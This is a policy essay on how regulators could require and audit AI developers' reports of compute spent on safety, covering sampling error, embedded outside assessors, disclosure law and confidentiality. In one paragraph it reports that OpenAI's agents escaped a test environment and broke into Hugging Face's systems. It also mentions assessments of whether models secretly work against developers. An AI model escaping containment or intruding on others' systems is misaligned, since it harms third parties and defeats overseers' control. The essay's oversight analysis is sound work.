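A regulator should allow estimates where no measurement exists or where measuring would cost more than the answer is worth. Plans for next year are always estimates. A developer may also have to estimate each activity's share of a building's cost, or the computation used to produce data that it bought. It shouldn't estimate total spending or reserved chip-hours, because it has invoices for both.

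The split between uses will usually need some estimating, and a random sample lets an auditor calculate the margin of error. Suppose an auditor picks 400 of Calder's research jobs, giving larger jobs a proportionally larger chance of selection, reads about each one and finds that about 5.7% were for safety. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.057 × 0.943 ÷ 400) = 2.3 percentage points

Calder's safety compute would then be $0.4 billion, give or take $0.16 billion. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would require reading about 2,100 jobs.

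If the overseer worries only about exaggeration, the auditor can sample only the jobs that Calder labelled as safety. Suppose 20 of 200 are ordinary research. Calder has then overstated its safety compute by about $40 million, with a margin of error of about $17 million. The auditor has read half as many jobs and has a much more precise answer. This sample would miss safety work under other labels, but a developer that wants credit for safety work has little reason to label it as something else.

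The permitted margin of error should depend on the quality of the records. A regulator might start with 1% for total spending, 3% for chip-hours and 10% for large categories of use, with closer checks on small categories that matter for safety. These numbers are judgements, and the regulator could tighten them as record-keeping improves. A developer that couldn't meet them would report a range and explain why. If the range crossed a legal threshold, the regulator could treat the developer as above the threshold until it produced better evidence, so that developers wouldn't benefit from keeping poor records.

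Estimates that are individually reasonable can still be mostly too high or mostly too low. If Calder forecasts its research spending honestly, actual spending should exceed the forecast about half the time. Assuming that the errors are independent, the probability that spending would exceed the forecast in at least seven of eight quarters by chance is (8 + 1) ÷ 2⁸, or 3.5%. An overseer who saw such a record should ask how Calder makes its forecasts.

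### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies recently gave outside assessors access to some of their internal systems. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

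Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out owning a stake in the company, and that METR staff working on other projects can't see this team's work. Some of Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

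OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire analyses models during training. METR assesses alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce looks for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

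*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) reports that Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who complains that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

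No assessor is clearly responsible for checking spending. OpenAI's list of what assessors may see includes models, source code, data, monitoring systems and technical documents, but not accounts or compute budgets. Anthropic's list of exclusions doesn't mention compute, so METR's team may well be able to see how much compute goes to safety research. Publishing that figure would be harder, because Anthropic regards information about its compute as commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

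Earlier reviews give little reason for optimism. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the most extensive independent assessment so far was supposed to verify how much compute went to safety, but that check was dropped midway. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators could address only seven questions agreed beforehand and couldn't query the main model involved. Under similar limits, an auditor couldn't do much with a year of job logs.

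Goyal and colleagues also tested how far one resource can replace another in an audit. More queries and computing power helped their simulated auditors more than access to the model's internals when they were estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. But access to the internals was decisive when a developer might have swapped the model's real answer for a false one. A cost audit may work similarly. An auditor who trusts Calder's labels can work from totals, but one who suspects that Calder has relabelled its jobs needs to inspect some of the jobs themselves.

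Safety researchers also aren't accountants, and the companies choose their own assessors. A better arrangement would have a financial auditor compare the job logs with suppliers' invoices and technical assessors read the sampled jobs. The regulator could approve both and set their questions, so that a developer couldn't drop the compute check halfway through.

### What a detailed report could reveal

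A detailed report could give rivals hints about which training methods work and when Calder's next model will appear. For example, they could estimate the release date if the report showed that Calder had reserved a large cluster for three months. A chip supplier that knew Calder still needed $3 billion of compute next year and had few alternatives would probably ask for a higher price.

Old figures reveal less than plans do, and some developers publish them voluntarily. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 6,144 chips for a pre-training run of 21.9 days, which is 3.2 million chip-hours. It gives about 10,500 chips for a reinforcement learning campaign of about four weeks, or roughly 7 million chip-hours. A competitor can therefore work out that the developer used about twice as many chip-hours for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. The developer evidently considered this safe to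 reveal, though a company with a bigger lead might have more to lose.

Investors would look for signs that a company was short of chips, losing customers or about to release something important. Traders who got such information early could profit at other shareholders' expense.

A foreign government would care more about where the chips are, how many a country's developers could combine in an emergency, and how far ahead those developers are. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares this with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could settle whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb, but inspectors could also use them to spy. The article argues that AI makes this problem worse by letting inspectors infer more from the same data. A report that lists data centres by location is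 therefore much riskier than one that gives a national total, and a cost overseer rarely needs the locations.

Secrecy and safety can conflict. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that what laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. One example is the amount of compute that Calder gives to AI agents doing research. A regulator would want this figure to judge how far Calder has automated its work, and rivals could use it for the same purpose.

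### Legal limits on collecting and publishing

US law protects a developer's cost breakdown fairly well once a federal agency has it. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets and many kinds of confidential business data without legal authority. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, exempts confidential commercial and financial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that this exemption applies when a company normally keeps the information private and the government promised to do the same, even without proof that release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. A reporting law should therefore include an explicit promise of confidentiality.

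A promise of confidentiality also limits what the government can do later. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that if a law guarantees confidentiality for trade secrets and the government then discloses them, the government may have taken the company's property and owe compensation. A company has a much weaker claim if it submits data under a law that expressly allows publication. Legislators should therefore decide what they want to publish before companies submit their first reports.

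Cost figures are less secure with Congress than with an agency. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, but the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, even if they reveal a trade secret. A committee could reduce the risk of a leak by having members read the figures at an agency's office instead of keeping copies. Under SB 53, California's public records law already doesn't apply to developers' quarterly summaries of risk from internal use of their models, so compute figures in those summaries could also be exempt. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to keep trade secrets confidential.

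Disclosure can also weaken competition. Rivals that exchange current costs or plans may find it easier to avoid competing, and US courts can treat such an exchange as illegal even without an agreement on prices. Confidential filing should be fairly safe legally, because a report that each company is required to send separately to a regulator isn't an agreement between companies. Publication can reduce competition even when it breaks no law. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete producers charged, hoping to help buyers. Prices rose by 15–20% within a year, probably because the producers could see when a rival gave a discount.

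For many years, US authorities generally accepted surveys of competitors if a third party ran them, the data were at least three months old, and at least five companies contributed, none with more than 25% of the total. They withdrew that guidance in 2023, partly because modern software can extract more information from old and combined data. A survey of frontier AI developers might not have met these conditions anyway, because a few companies account for most of the spending.

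Once a developer has listed its shares, as Anthropic did in November, an SEC rule called Regulation FD generally forbids it to give important information to selected investors or analysts before the public. The rule doesn't cover reports to a regulator, but a leak from the regulator could also give some investors the information first. The STOCK Act of 2012 bars members of Congress and federal employees from trading on confidential information they get through their jobs. A regulator that publishes figures should release them to everyone at once, preferably while the markets are closed. A developer also has to make sure that its confidential report doesn't contradict what it tells shareholders.

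The US Constitution's protection of free speech limits what the government can force a company to say. Courts generally accept a requirement to disclose plain facts in commercial advertising if it is reasonable and not too burdensome, but they disagree about how far this extends to disclosures outside advertising. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected a rule that would have made some companies state that they hadn't found their products to be "conflict free", which implied moral blame for a war. In 2024 another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, even though the reports went to the state's attorney general.

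A requirement to report chip-hours and dollars would probably be easier to defend than either of those rules. Asking Calder whether its safety spending is adequate would be riskier, because the answer is an opinion on a disputed subject. A requirement to report the safety share would fall somewhere in between. A regulator could make it easier to defend by defining the category technically, letting the developer add an explanation and not requiring it to endorse the definition.

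### Ways to protect the figures

Confidential filing gives an overseer all the detail while keeping it from rivals. But the public then has to trust that the regulator reads the reports and acts on them. If Calder halved its safety compute and the regulator did nothing, nobody outside could object. An audit office could reduce this problem by checking the regulator's work and publishing its conclusions without the underlying data. Having someone independent judge what stays secret also helps. METR (2026) reviewed five redactions in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property, but METR found that one of those contained only other commercially sensitive information. METR considered all five reasonable because publication would have disadvantaged Anthropic without much improving public understanding.

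That arrangement works only if the reviewer can discuss the redactions. In a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, gave the company a 61-page report but published only a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers couldn't independently disclose the redactions. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where explicitly noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A regulator could attach a similar statement to every public summary of a cost report.

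Delaying publication protects a company's plans but still lets the public see the details eventually. If Calder's figures became public six months after each quarter, rivals would learn little about its current experiments, and journalists and researchers could still compare Calder's promises with what it had done. But companies may replace models quickly, so with a longer delay the public might not learn that Calder had skimped on testing a model until Calder had replaced it. Delayed publication therefore works best if the regulator gets the figures immediately.

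Ranges are simple, but they can hide large changes and exaggerate small ones. Suppose Calder reports spending between $0.25 billion and $0.5 billion on safety compute. It could cut the true amount by 35%, from $0.4 billion to $0.26 billion, and still publish the same range. But a small increase from $0.49 billion to $0.51 billion would move it into the next range. A regulator could use narrow ranges for small but important items and wide ones for the total. It could also publish the direction of any change above 20%.

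Industry totals reveal less about any one company, but with so few developers they protect secrets imperfectly. Suppose Calder and two competitors report their research compute and safety compute, in billions of dollars:

| Developer | Research compute | Safety compute | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder | 7.0 | 0.4 | 5.7% |
| Competitor A | 10.0 | 1.2 | 12% |
| Competitor B | 8.0 | 0.1 | 1.3% |
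| **Published total** | **25.0** | **1.7** | **6.8%** |

Calder can subtract its own figures from the total and learn that its two competitors spend $18 billion between them. If it has a good estimate for one, it can estimate the other. The public sees an average safety share of 6.8% and cannot tell that Competitor B spends almost nothing on safety. Publishing only totals therefore protects the worst performer much better than it protects trade secrets. A regulator could also publish the lowest share without naming the company, which would at least show that one company spends very little on safety.

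### The developers' objections

The first argument against detailed reporting is that it would take a lot of work. Calder runs millions of computing jobs a year, and its engineers label them while trying to get experiments to work. Making those labels reliable would take time from people who are in short supply, including the safety researchers whose computing jobs would attract the most questions. Governments might want different categories, and each change of definition would mean recalculating old figures. Developers could do all this work and still produce a number that nobody knows how to interpret. Google took a similar position in 2025, when it asked the US government to avoid "overbroad disclosure requirements", according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*.

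For the largest companies, the expense of reporting is a weak part of the objection. If Calder hired 30 people at $300,000 each and paid $5 million for audits, reporting would cost $14 million, about 0.1% of its spending. A newcomer that spent $200 million a year and had the same reporting costs would pay 7%, so a detailed duty should apply only to the largest developers. The loss of engineers' time is harder to price, but software can fill in most labels from each job's team and project. Regulators could also save companies considerable work by agreeing on one form.

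Asking for less precise information doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Model Maps* (2026) discusses a California law that requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data but not exactly where it came from, and warns that such loose requirements may lead to uninformative compliance. Developers still have to prepare a document, but readers learn little from it. A short list of exact figures would be more useful than a long description, and probably cheaper to produce.

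In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want policies on automated AI research to impose low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear, and to avoid systematically disadvantaging more careful companies. A quarterly report from job logs could meet these criteria, since Calder can use the same figures to manage its own costs, but a daily public breakdown probably would not.

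Secrecy is a stronger objection than cost, because a company can recover from a few million dollars of paperwork but can't undo a leak. One government database with every developer's budgets and plans would be an obvious target for foreign spies, even if each company had protected its own records well. Officials and assessors also change jobs. The Indian Express reported that the laboratories worried assessors could take secrets to rivals, and that the parties discussed having employees watch assessors at work and barring assessors from working at two laboratories at once. If reporting helped a less careful developer catch up, it could make the public less safe.

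Governments already hold sensitive tax, defence and drug-company data, so they have some experience of keeping secrets, though they have also had some famous failures. The best protection is to collect less. A regulator needs Calder's compute by broad category, but it can usually do without experiment names, details of methods and cluster locations. Its auditors can read the job logs at Calder's offices and take away only their conclusions. The regulator can keep plans for future runs in a separate system that very few people can open, and delete details it no longer needs.

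These precautions don't remove the risk, particularly for plans, because even a total can help a rival. But developers already share much of this information with cloud companies, some of which build competing models. Google, for example, supplies Anthropic's chips, so it must know a good deal about how many Anthropic uses. A developer that trusts a competitor with such records under contract can hardly argue that no public authority could hold them safely, though it can reasonably ask for protection at least as strict.
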